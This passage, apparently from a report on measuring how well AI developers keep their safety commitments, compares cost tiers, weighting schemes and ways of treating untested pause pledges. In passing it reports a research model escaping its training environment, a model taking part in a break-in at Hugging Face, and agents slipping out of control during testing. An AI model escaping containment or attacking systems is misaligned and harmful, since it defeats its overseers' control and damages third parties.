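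In September, OpenAI paused training a second time. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked this pause to a research model that got out of a restricted training environment on September 20. In August, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) had quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI "will act unilaterally" until the industry agrees on shared standards. That statement is too vague to score, but the second pause is consistent with it.

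### Cheaper tests

Companies have a worse record on the promises that were easiest to keep. xAI and Mistral both promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks. xAI published its full version six months late, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish one.

OpenAI made another promise in May 2026 that would take little effort to keep. In a document published to comply with California's SB 53, it committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the documents for the three major releases that followed. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it was complying with the law, and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

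OpenAI clearly kept one of its easier promises. In October 2025 it agreed with California's attorney general to add a director to its nonprofit's board within a year who would not also sit on the board of its business. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano more than six weeks before the deadline. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a harsh assessment by critics of the company's restructuring, acknowledges that the appointment met the requirement.

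Moderately costly promises are harder to judge. OpenAI says that when its models approached the High level for biology in June 2025, it strengthened its safeguards and expanded testing, as its framework required. No evidence contradicts this, but the only evidence for it is OpenAI's own account.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune (2026) also reported, concerns another promise of middling cost, to protect against misalignment.

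The framework also requires "appropriate security controls" while OpenAI is developing models at the High level. One such model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. No court has ruled on those claims. OpenAI has said that it focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which models used tools.

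### The record so far

Ten cases are too few to fill five cost tiers, so the table uses three. Low-cost promises take little more than staff time. Medium-cost promises need continuing spending on staff and computing power. High-cost promises require a developer to give up a major customer, a release or time spent training its best models.

| Promise | Test | Developer's account | Outcome | Cost and reason |
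|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2024: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Full version came in August 2025 | Published a draft in February | Partly kept | Low: a small team can write it |
| Mistral, 2024: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | No full version by July 2026 | Did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey | Broken | Low: a small team can write it |
| OpenAI, May 2026: give each new model risk tiers | Three major releases without published tiers | "Confident" that it complies with the law | Disputed | Low: mostly adds a section to existing documents |
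| OpenAI, October 2025: add a nonprofit-only director within a year | Appointed in September 2026 | Announced the appointment | Kept | Low: one seat on a board of 11 |
| OpenAI, April 2025: guard against biological misuse at the High level | Models approached that level in June 2025 | Strengthened safeguards and testing | Kept | Middle: safeguards need staff and computing power |
| OpenAI, April 2025: guard against misalignment at the High level in cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Wording was ambiguous and didn't cover this model | Disputed | Middle: new safeguards, perhaps a short delay |
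| OpenAI, April 2025: use appropriate security while developing High-level models | Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Monitoring focused on the riskiest work | Disputed | Middle: monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power it covers |
| Anthropic, by February 2026: no mass surveillance or autonomous weapons | Pentagon demanded unrestricted use | Refused because of those two concerns | Kept | High: lost a $200m contract and other government business |
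| OpenAI, April 2025: halt work on a Critical model until it has specified safeguards | Astra, August 2026 | Paused work that fell short of new controls | Kept or partly kept | High: delays later models |
| OpenAI, April 2025: withhold capable models until risks are low enough | Newer Astra model, September 2026 | Model did not meet the bar | Kept | High: gives up sales of a new model |

The next table gives the share of commitments kept in each tier. A partly kept commitment counts as half. The low end of each range is the share if every contested case is judged as harshly as possible, and the high end is the share if every one is judged as leniently as possible.

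| Cost | Promises | Clearly kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 1 | 38–63% |
| Middle | 3 | 1 | 33–100% |
| High | 3 | 2 | 83–100% |

Seven of the ten promises are OpenAI's, enough to compare the weighting methods on its record alone. With the harshest verdicts, OpenAI scores 50% on a plain count, 54% with tier weights of 1, 2 and 3, and 69% if each tier weighs ten times as much as the one below. With the kindest verdicts, it scores 100% under any weights. The disputed verdicts affect its score more than the choice between these weights.

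### Does adherence fall as cost rises?

In these ten cases, adherence if anything rises with cost, but the evidence is extremely weak. Developers clearly kept two of the three high-cost promises and one of the four low-cost ones. If cost had no effect and the three kept promises were distributed at random among the seven, the high-cost group would do at least this well 37% of the time. Only the most extreme result, in which developers kept all three high-cost promises and broke all four low-cost ones, would have been surprising, with a 3% probability of happening by chance.

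The ten cases are also not fully independent. The break-in at Hugging Face and the pause in training involved the same company and happened within the same few weeks. The worst results among the low-cost promises come from xAI and Mistral, neither of which has a promise in the high-cost group, so the table may reflect differences between companies as much as differences in cost. The White House study is evidence against this explanation, since companies did far better on reporting capabilities than on guarding against insider threats.

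The table leaves out OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research. If a scorer classed that promise as costly and judged it broken, that one case would lower the share of promises kept in the top cost group from 83–100% to 63–75%. The most costly promises, to pause training unilaterally, are mostly missing from the table because developers weakened or withdrew them before they were tested.

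OpenAI's record resembles developer B's in one way. OpenAI stopped valuable training but has not published risk tiers, though doing so would require very little sacrifice. That fits the earlier suggestion that easy promises mainly test how well organised a company is.

### Which breaches come to light

Anyone can check online whether Mistral has published a safety framework, but almost everything known about OpenAI's training pause comes from OpenAI. Outsiders are therefore much more likely to notice when a developer breaks a public promise that is easy to keep than an internal one that is hard to keep.

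This could make adherence seem to rise with cost even if it doesn't. Suppose developers break 30% of their promises at every level of cost. Outsiders notice 90% of the breaches of low-cost promises and 30% of the breaches of high-cost ones, and count all other promises as kept. They would then record developers as keeping 73% of low-cost promises and 91% of high-cost ones.

Sometimes even the developer doesn't notice. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the July attack on Hugging Face only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the attack had hit one of OpenAI's own systems instead, the public might never have heard about it.

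Developers also have good reasons to publicise the costly commitments they keep. Nolan observed that OpenAI and Anthropic, both reportedly preparing to go public, seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. 刘 described some online commenters who suspected that a "safety pause" could be a flattering explanation for a training run that had gone badly. There is no evidence that this happened in August, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a real safety pause from a failed run.

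For low-cost commitments, the bias runs the other way. Kept ones are underreported, because journalists rarely report that a company published a document on time. Some collections exclude kept commitments on purpose. *Artificial Guarantees*, compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, lists only inconsistent statements, shifting positions and broken promises. It may be useful for holding companies to account, but an adherence score based on it would be close to zero for every company.

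The ten cases have the same problem: xAI and Mistral are in the table because their failures attracted attention. Stelling and colleagues checked 18 companies and found that 12 had published a framework. Including all 18 in the table would raise the share of cheap promises kept from 38–63% to 63–68%.

Scorers can reduce this bias by choosing which promises to score before they look for outcomes. For example, they could investigate every specific commitment in a company's framework. If nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept a commitment, scorers should record the outcome as unknown, because counting it as kept would reward secrecy.

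### Vague promises

A developer is rarely caught breaking a vague promise, because it can usually find a reading under which it did nothing wrong. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depends partly on the layout of a table in OpenAI's framework. One column lists the safeguards required for a model at the High level in cybersecurity, including protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely in-house. That column doesn't say how autonomous the model has to be, but the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, mentions models that can also act autonomously over long periods. Someone who reads the columns separately will conclude that OpenAI broke its promise, but the description of the risks could also be read as a condition on the safeguards, in which case the promise might not have applied.

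A single vague word can also make a commitment hard to score. OpenAI's agreement with California requires the nonprofit to staff and resource its safety committee properly. Critics doubt that a handful of part-time directors is enough, but the dispute is hard to settle without an agreed number of staff or a budget. Commitments to "appropriate" security or "sufficiently" reduced risks have the same problem.

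Sometimes it isn't clear what a developer promised. ControlAI lists a commitment by Anthropic not to advance state-of-the-art capabilities, and contrasts it with the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic said "raises the industry bar for intelligence". If Anthropic promised this without qualification, it broke one of the most costly promises any AI developer has made, since keeping it would have meant never releasing a leading model. But ControlAI gives only a one-line summary of the promise, so a scorer would need the original wording to tell whether Anthropic made a commitment or stated a preference.

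Leaving out disputed cases would reward developers for making vague promises. In the table, it would raise the share of middling promises kept to 100%, based on a single case. Reporting a range, as above, at least shows readers how much the result depends on the promises' wording.

Courts may eventually settle some of these disputes, because SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow their own frameworks since January 2026. But companies still decide what to put in those frameworks, so one that fears a lawsuit could keep its promises more carefully or write vaguer ones. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as its most demanding promise was being tested for the first time.

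### Ranking costs without knowing the outcomes

Whoever sorted the ten promises into tiers already knew which ones the developers had kept. That knowledge can influence even an honest scorer's ranking, because kept promises may look easy in hindsight and broken ones hard. Someone who expects companies to break costly promises can also easily arrange the tiers to fit that expectation.

A scorer could easily justify two changes to the table. Anthropic's promise could move to the middle group because the Pentagon contract was worth less than 2% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which 刘 puts at over $11.5bn. OpenAI's promise of appropriate security could move to the top group because the company reported great cost and delays from securing its research.

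| Cost | Clearly kept, original tiers | Clearly kept, after two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Middle | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| High | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Both changes are defensible, and together they reverse the order of the middle and top groups.

The remedy is to have people rank the costs without seeing the outcomes. It could work like this:

1. An organiser writes a short card for each promise, with its exact wording, what the developer would have to do to keep it, and the developer's size and main rivals at the time. The card leaves out the developer's name and everything that happened after the test began.
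2. The organiser mixes in promises that nobody has tested, so that raters can't assume each card ended in a scandal or a sacrifice.
3. Several raters, working separately, look at the cards in pairs and choose the more expensive promise. Ten promises make 45 pairs, which is a manageable number.
4. The organiser publishes the combined ranking, along with how often the raters agreed, before anyone attaches the outcomes.
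5. Other people, who haven't seen the ranking, decide whether the developers kept their promises.

The last step matters because judges can be biased in either direction. A judge who knows that a promise was costly might be more lenient about a partial halt.

Famous cases are hard to disguise. Anyone who follows AI would recognise a developer that refused a defence ministry unrestricted use of its model. The organiser could recruit people who know about business costs but don't follow AI news, ask them afterwards which cases they recognised, and check whether the ranking changes when their answers about those cases are excluded.

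A better solution is to rank each promise by cost when the developer makes it, since nobody knows the outcome yet. Raters would have to state their assumptions about competitors, because a pause costs more if competitors carry on. OpenAI's rewritten framework would be a good place to start, if the raters finish before any of its promises comes due.

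## How uncertain costs change the scores

Nobody outside an AI company can say exactly what keeping an expensive promise would cost it. In the invented example, a tenfold error in the cost of delaying a release greatly changes developer A's score but leaves developer B ahead. In other comparisons, including one between OpenAI and Anthropic, a much smaller change in the weights reverses the ranking.

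### Why costs are hard to estimate

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $100m a week after running costs. Outsiders can't look that figure up. They can sometimes estimate the developer's sales, but they would have to guess how much it spends on computing power to run each model.

Even a company with full access to its own accounts would struggle to estimate the cost of a four-week delay, because it has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The delay costs $400m if customers spend their money elsewhere during those weeks, but $40m if they only postpone nine-tenths of their purchases. Receiving the postponed $360m four weeks late costs only about $1.4m, at the 5% a year in the EPA's rule of thumb.

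The number of sales a developer loses by delaying a release probably depends on the model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between hundreds of them. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of the rival models in the comparison didn't visibly change. Delaying a model like that should cost its maker relatively little, since many customers would have kept paying for the older one.

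Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash took no obvious business from the comparison models, including Google's own older one, so Fradkin suggests that it expanded the market. If Google had delayed the release, it would have lost sales that none of its older models was making. Fradkin's case studies date from early 2025 and cover a marketplace that took in about $200,000 a day and was used mostly for programming and role-play, so the patterns may not hold for ordinary chatbot subscribers.

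Those subscribers seem to switch easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey in which 82.4% of 170 active users used at least two AI models. Easy switching doesn't settle whether a delay loses sales or postpones them, because subscribers who leave for a rival can also return easily.

The cost of keeping a promise also depends on when the developer has to act on it. A four-week delay costs more just after a rival has released a better model than in a month with no major releases. Raters who estimate the cost when the developer makes the promise can't foresee such events, so they should give a range instead of a single figure.

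### Large changes in scores, no change in order

B ranks above A as long as the delay costs more than $6m, the combined cost of the system card and outside testing. The next table shows both scores at different delay costs, with the other costs unchanged and the untested pause in training left out.

| Cost of the delay | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| $400m | 6% | 99% |
| $40m | 39% | 91% |
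| $6m | 81% | 81% |
| $0 | 100% | 77% |

The dollar scores are extreme and unreliable. A scores 39% if customers postpone most of their purchases, but only 6% if they abandon them. The dollar ranking is robust, because B stays ahead unless the delay costs the developer less than $6m, or 1.5% of the $400m at stake.

If B's model wasn't ready anyway, the delay cost B nothing. The same can't be true of A, which released its model instead of waiting. B then scores 77% and A still scores 6%, and A would overtake B only if waiting would have cost A less than $7.8m. But if the delay cost B nothing, its lead is only weak evidence in its favour, because the lead comes almost entirely from the size of A's breach. The only promise B paid to keep was the insider-threat programme, which A also kept.

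### Why tiers are not safer

A scorer who doesn't know whether the delay costs $40m or $400m might prefer cost tiers, which require only a judgement about which promise costs more, but tiers make the developers' ranking much more fragile. The delay outweighs the system card and outside testing by only 4 to 3. Both developers score 70% if the delay and the insider-threat programme swap tiers, and both score 60% if the insider-threat programme and outside testing swap instead. B leads in only two of the 24 possible orders of the four promises.

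An adherence score is a composite indicator, which combines several measures into one number. The OECD and European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that the weights in a weighted average are rates of exchange. They determine how much of one measure makes up for a lack of another, although people usually think of them as measures of importance.

If a scorer weights promises by their cost in dollars, keeping the promise to delay offsets breaking between 40 and 400 promises like the system card one, depending on how many sales the delay loses. If the scorer uses tiers to avoid that uncertainty, it offsets only 4, which is well below the dollar range.

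The result is less fragile when the weights double with each tier. With these weights, B still leads by 80% to 73% if the delay and the insider-threat programme swap places, and it leads whenever the delay ranks above both the system card and outside testing. The tier result is therefore fragile mainly because the tiers are evenly spaced, which nobody has justified, rather than because their order is uncertain.

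### Why logarithms are not a neutral compromise

As another compromise, a scorer could weight each promise by the logarithm of its cost so that a few huge costs don't dominate, but the result would then depend on the unit used for the costs.

| Unit of cost | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 70% | 56% |
| Thousands of dollars | 66% | 60% |
| Millions of dollars | 43% | 85% |

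If costs are measured in dollars, the system card has a weight of 6, because a million is 10 to the power of 6, and the delay has a weight of 8.6. If they are measured in millions of dollars, the weights are 0 and 2.6. Changing the unit subtracts the same amount from every weight, which changes the ratios between them. The choice of unit alone can therefore change which developer leads, with B ahead if the unit is larger than $12,500 and A ahead if it is smaller.

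The OECD handbook gives a similar example of an index that combines temperature and humidity and compares each country with the highest value. One country's score rises slightly from one year to the next if the temperatures are in Celsius, but falls slightly if they are in Fahrenheit. The two scales have different zero points, so 40 degrees isn't meaningfully twice as hot as 20 degrees. The logarithm of a cost has an equally arbitrary zero.

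Small costs make the problem worse. The filter against biological weapons requests costs $100,000 a year, or $0.1 million, and the logarithm of 0.1 is −1. If A had also promised to run this filter, A would score 28% if it kept the promise and 56% if it broke it.

Using the logarithm of cost causes no problem in the item response model, because the model subtracts a promise's cost from the developer's willingness to bear cost. Changing the unit of cost shifts both by the same amount on the log scale, so the difference stays the same.

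A scorer who wants a compromise between a plain count and dollar weights can raise each cost to a power instead. A power of 0 gives every promise a weight of 1, and a power of 1 gives dollar weights. A power of one half, the square root, gives A 28% and B 88%. Changing the unit multiplies every weight by the same number, so the scores don't change.

Even a weak belief in cost weights is enough to prefer B, which leads for any power above about 0.135. At that power, the delay counts for only a little more than two system cards, so even a scorer who thinks dollar weights are far too steep would probably rank B first, provided that cost is the right basis for the weights.

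### Errors in every cost at once

All the costs are uncertain, not just the delay's. If no estimate is wrong by more than a factor of three, the delay would cost at least $133m, and the system card and outside testing together would cost at most $18m, so the order of A and B in dollars can't change.

Some estimates will be worse than that. A scorer can allow for this by simulation, multiplying each cost by its own random factor, recalculating the scores and repeating the process thousands of times. Suppose that about two-thirds of the random factors change a cost by less than a factor of three, and about 5% change it by more than a factor of nine. (In technical terms, the errors are independent and lognormal, and a factor of three is one standard deviation.)

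A would then score higher than B in about 0.3% of draws. In nine draws out of ten, A's score would lie between about 1% and 45%, and B's between about 85% and 100%. If the typical error were a factor of ten instead of three, A would score higher in about 12% of draws.

The assumption that the cost errors are independent matters less than one might expect. A scorer who overestimates every cost by the same factor still gets the right scores. The order could change if a scorer overestimates the cost of the delay and underestimates the costs of the system card and outside testing, perhaps by noticing lost sales but overlooking staff time. Even then, the errors would have to multiply to a factor of about 67.

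The choice of method matters far more than these errors. Replacing dollar weights with a plain count puts A ahead every time. The OECD handbook reports something similar for the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries by how well they create and use technology. Its simulation of 23 countries varied the weights, the experts who chose them, the set of indicators and the method of combining them. On average, countries moved almost three places from their published rank.

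The method of combining the indicators was among the largest influences on the ranking. With equal weights, South Korea came fifth when the indicators were added and sixteenth when multiplied together. With the method fixed, the ranking became much more stable, though the weights still mattered. The writers concluded that people who disagree about how to combine indicators are very unlikely to produce a robust index. The same is probably true of people who disagree about whether to weight promises by cost.

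### Stated weights and actual influence

Even a weight that everyone accepts may not have the effect people expect. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured a component's influence as the share of variation in overall scores that would disappear, on average, if that component were the same for everyone. In their example, a dean gives equal weight to professors' publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications vary much more among professors than the other two, they can account for 78% of the variation in the overall score, while teaching and administration account for less than 2% each.

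The United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index had the opposite problem. It gave school enrolment a weight of 11% and income a weight of 33%, but by this measure their influence was almost equal, at about 81% and 84%. Countries with high incomes also tend to have high enrolment, so the shares add up to more than 100%, and either component alone would rank countries in much the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

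Changing the weights often can't fix this. Paruolo and colleagues tried to correct five indices and found that, for four of them, no set of positive weights would give every component its intended influence. They suggest that index makers avoid presenting weights as measures of importance and publish each component's actual influence.

The White House study of AI companies has a similar gap between weight and influence. Watermarking makes up 13% of the score, but 14 of the 16 companies got full marks for it, while Stability AI missed one indicator and Apple got no marks. If we leave Apple out and divide the variation in the other companies' scores among the eight commitments, watermarking accounts for less than 2% of it and red-teaming for about 15%, even though red-teaming makes up only 10% of the score.

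A scorer can use this to decide which costs to estimate carefully. For A and B, time spent estimating the cost of the insider-threat programme, which both ran, would be better spent estimating the cost of the delay.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In the White House study, OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Anthropic met 24. Wang and colleagues' detailed scores show that both companies met 21 of the indicators and both missed two others, so which company scores higher depends on the remaining seven.

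| Met only by Anthropic | Met only by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Insider-threat programme | Limiting staff access to model weights |
| Reporting a model's limitations | Advancing privacy |
| Reporting appropriate uses | Research on society's greatest challenges |
| | Education and training for students and workers |

If the insider-threat programme counts twice and every other indicator counts once, both companies score 25 out of 31. If the programme counts more than twice, Anthropic leads. A cost-weighted score could easily give it that much weight, because running such a programme takes continuing work, while reporting a model's limitations takes a few paragraphs.

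But a scorer who weights one indicator by cost should weight the others by cost too. If the two reporting indicators cost so little that they count for almost nothing, the insider-threat programme has to outweigh all four of OpenAI's indicators instead of two. Research on society's greatest challenges could cost far more than any security programme. If it counts as much as five ordinary indicators, and the reporting indicators keep their original weight, Anthropic needs the insider-threat programme to count for more than six.

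Grouping similar indicators can also remove the effect. Limiting access to model weights is a security measure too. A scorer who gives extra weight to security as a whole raises both companies' scores equally, and OpenAI stays ahead.

If a scorer started with equal weights and applied the same random errors as for A and B, Anthropic would lead in more than a third of draws, compared with 0.3% for A. OpenAI's lead is so small that errors in the weights would often reverse it. Another reasonable change favours OpenAI. When Wang and colleagues average the eight commitments instead of the 30 indicators, OpenAI's lead grows from three points to eight, and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

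The verdicts are uncertain as well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might keep quiet about an insider-threat programme for security reasons. If OpenAI had one at the time, the programme's weight would not affect the comparison. Palantir's results are also inconsistent, since the detailed scores credit it with an insider-threat programme and full marks for protecting model weights, while the text lists it among the companies with no marks for that commitment.

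### Moving the tiers in the real cases

The record of ten real promises, seven of them OpenAI's, is a more direct test because its tiers were meant to reflect cost. OpenAI's promise of appropriate security could move from the middle tier to the top. The promise to guard against misalignment could also move up, because keeping it might have delayed a release. The promise to halt development could move down if the pause barely affected OpenAI's sales.

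The following scores use the harshest verdicts, under which OpenAI broke all three disputed promises and only partly kept its promise to halt development.

| Change to the tiers | Plain count | Weights of 1, 2 and 3 | Weights of 1, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 54% | 69% |
| Security moves up | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Security and misalignment move up | 50% | 47% | 39% |
| Halting development moves down | 50% | 54% | 82% |

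Moving the security promise up one tier removes OpenAI's entire gain from cost weighting. With the steepest weights, OpenAI's score drops by 19 points, because these verdicts treat the promise as broken and it now counts ten times as much. Moving down the promise to halt development raises OpenAI's score, because OpenAI gets only half credit for that promise.

With evenly spaced weights, no change in the table moves the score by more than seven points. Even spacing therefore looks safer here, although it made the comparison between A and B more fragile. When a ranking depends on one very expensive promise, steep weights make it more stable if the scorer has put that promise in the right tier, but magnify the error if the tier is wrong.

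Since OpenAI scores 100% with the kindest verdicts, its score could be anywhere from 39% to 100%.

The other three developers have only one promise each in the record, so their scores don't depend on the tiers. Anthropic scores 100% even if its refusal of unrestricted military use moves down to the middle tier. xAI scores 50% and Mistral 0%. Anthropic always ranks first, sometimes tied with OpenAI. OpenAI ranks anywhere from joint first to third, behind xAI, which published its one promised document late. Anthropic's rank looks more certain than OpenAI's only because Anthropic has been tested on fewer promises, so any range of ranks should appear with the number of promises tested.

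### What a scorer should publish

Some country rankings already give a range of ranks for each country. The Global Innovation Index, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, ranks 139 economies, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre checks it every year. In *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) recalculated the ranking 5,000 times, varying the weights, the treatment of missing data and the method of averaging. They published the range that covered the middle 90% of each economy's ranks.

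For 85 economies, the range was narrower than ten places. For seven, it was wider than 20, and the auditors advised readers not to take those ranks at face value. Brunei, officially 88th, had a range 33 places wide. Before 2016, more than 40 economies had ranges wider than 20 places. Lagüera González and colleagues credit the improvement to a stricter minimum data requirement for including an economy, rather than to better weights. A scorer of AI developers could refuse to rank any developer with fewer than, say, five tested promises.

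A range of ranks understates the uncertainty if the scorer varies the weights too little. The auditors let the weight of each of the index's five "input" groups vary between 10% and 30%, a factor of three. Estimates of what a release delay costs can easily differ by a factor of ten, so varying costs by only a factor of three would make a ranking of AI developers look more certain than it is. The scorer should publish the range of costs used and give separate ranges of ranks for a plain count, tiers and dollars. Combining them would hide that A and B change places mainly because of the method.

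The scorer should also publish the weight at which each comparison between two developers reverses. A range of ranks depends on the scorer's opinion of which costs are plausible, but readers can compare a reversal point with their own estimates. With 16 developers there are 120 pairs, so it makes sense to report only the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. If two developers faced the same tests, the scorer can list the promises that only one of them kept, as in the table for OpenAI and Anthropic, and readers can add up the weights on each side. If they faced different tests, the scorer has to calculate the reversal point from the full scores.

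For the comparisons above, the entries could look like this:

| Comparison | Leader | When the order changes | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, in dollars | B | The delay costs less than $6m | $40m to $400m |
| A and B, by tier | B | Tied if the delay moves down one rank | Uncertain |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, White House indicators | OpenAI | The insider-threat programme counts for more than two other indicators | Unknown |

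B would still lead if the delay cost only $20m (first row), and Anthropic would come first if an insider-threat programme were worth three ordinary indicators (last row).

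## Commitments that have never been tested

The scores of developers A and B have so far left out their untested promise to pause training. Keeping it would cost each developer $3bn, about seven times as much as its other four promises combined. If promises are weighted by dollar cost, how a scorer treats this promise affects the two scores more than everything A and B have done.

### Why expensive promises rarely face a test

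A company can release many models without testing its promise to pause, because that promise applies only when a model becomes more dangerous than any the company has built before. A promise to publish a system card, by contrast, is tested with every new model.

The developer usually decides whether a commitment's condition has been met, and the decision can be close. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, roughly the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Reaching the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing aims of their own, and it published a report on sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later it adopted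 a new policy that no longer contained the threshold.

Promises that depend on rivals are even harder to test. No company has offered to pause before its rivals do. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

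A developer can also withdraw a promise when it expects that keeping it will soon be costly, as has happened with pause pledges. The costly promises still in force are therefore probably those that seem far from being tested.

### Counting untested promises as kept

In formal logic, the commitment "if our model reaches the threshold, we will pause" is vacuously true of any company whose model never reaches the threshold. Even a company that builds no AI models would have a perfect record on it. Many companies got full marks for watermarking in the White House study in the same way, because they made no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make them averaged about 84%.

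Marks for untested commitments can noticeably raise a company's overall score. Suppose a company that makes no audio or image models meets 16 of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues used, which is about average, and four of those 16 are for watermarking. It scores 53%. Excluding the four watermarking indicators, it would score 12 out of 26, or 46%.

The effect is far larger when the untested promise is expensive and the weights reflect cost. If a scorer counts A's promise to pause as kept, A's dollar score rises from 6% to 88%, although A broke the only costly promise it has had to keep. Any developer could raise its score in the same way by promising to pause at a level of danger it doesn't expect to reach for decades.

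### Leaving them out

The formula for the adherence score excludes untested promises, so developers get no credit for promises they haven't had to keep. But this can make a record of cheap promises look complete. If developer C added a promise to pause, which would also cost it $3bn, it would still score 100% for publishing a system card and allowing outside testing, even though those two promises would account for only 0.2% of the total cost of its promises.

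A coverage figure reveals the problem only if the scorer weights it the same way as the score. A and B have faced tests on four of their five promises, so coverage is 80% by count, but it is 67% when weighted by tier and 12% when weighted by dollars.

### Scoring both extremes

A scorer can also calculate lower and upper bounds, as Mushkani does for missing evidence.

**lowest score = kept weight ÷ total weight**

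**highest score = (kept weight + untested weight) ÷ total weight**

The total weight now includes the untested promises. For A and B, the two calculations give these ranges:

| Weight of each promise | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain count) | 60–80% | 40–60% |
| Tier number | 40–73% | 47–80% |
| Dollars | 1–88% | 12–99.8% |

The economist Charles Manski has studied such bounds since around 1990, for problems such as surveys that some people don't answer. If a researcher assumes nothing about the missing answers, the width of the range equals the share that is missing. The untested promise to pause makes up 88% of the dollar weight, so each dollar range is about 88 points wide. Checking the other four promises more carefully wouldn't narrow these ranges.

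Manski starts with the range that needs no assumptions and then shows how much each assumption narrows it. A reader can stop at the first assumption that seems implausible. The ranges for A and B overlap because they allow for A pausing while B continues. If both developers would pause, or both would continue, B ranks above A by tier and in dollars.

That modest assumption is enough to rank A and B, but it leaves both scores almost completely unknown. A scorer could reasonably publish the ranking but decline to publish a dollar percentage for either.

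### Replacing the range with a probability

Readers often want a single number. To get one, a scorer can estimate the probability *p* that the developer would keep the untested promise, and give it that share of the credit:

**expected score = (kept weight + *p* × untested weight) ÷ total weight**

If *p* is 50% for both developers, A scores 45% in dollars and B scores 56%. But $1,500m of A's $1,526m of credit comes from this guess about *p*, so these figures add less to the ranges than they appear to.

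The formula is more useful for working out what someone would have to believe to rank A first. Keeping its promises has cost B $394m more than it has cost A, which is 13% of the $3bn cost of the pause. If promises are weighted in dollars, A therefore ranks first only if it is at least 13 percentage points more likely than B to pause. With tier weights, the gap has to be 20 points. Since A broke a $400m promise and B kept one, it is hard to see why anyone would think A that much more likely to pause.

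The estimate of *p* has to come from somewhere, and the obvious source is the developer's record. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for this kind of problem in the eighteenth century:

**chance of keeping the next promise = (kept + 1) ÷ (tested + 2)**

The rule follows from assuming that, before the first test, every possible rate of keeping promises is equally likely. A developer with no record gets 1/2. One that has kept ten promises out of ten gets 11/12, or about 92%. The rule never gives 100%, which is sensible because even a perfect record could be partly luck.

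Laplace's rule, applied to all the promises together, gives A a 67% chance of pausing because it kept three of four, and B a 50% chance because it kept two of four. The 17-point gap is enough to reverse the dollar ranking, with A at 59% and B at 56%. But A's higher estimate comes from a system card and some outside testing, and A failed the test that most resembled a pause.

Developers are more likely to keep some promises than others, so their record should not be pooled across all of them. Ten published system cards are good evidence that a developer will publish an eleventh. But if the same developer has no record on promises costing billions, Laplace's rule, applied to those promises alone, gives a 50% chance that it will keep one, and the ten system cards don't change that estimate.

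The low-cost promises are relevant only if the scorer has a model that links them to the high-cost one, as the item response model does through cost. Suppose the pause has a cost of 6 on the scale used earlier for A and B, and developers are equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Ten kept promises with the same cost as the system card would raise the estimated chance of a pause from 1.0% to 1.4%. A single four-week delay would raise it to 1.6%. The low percentages reflect the invented levels of willingness, but the small increase shows that keeping ten low-cost promises is weak evidence that a developer would keep a very high-cost one.

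### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

All of these methods assume that the promise still exists. Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready when a model reached a threshold, the company would have to stop.

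The promise had an escape clause, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, traces how it broadened. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival reached, or was about to reach, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

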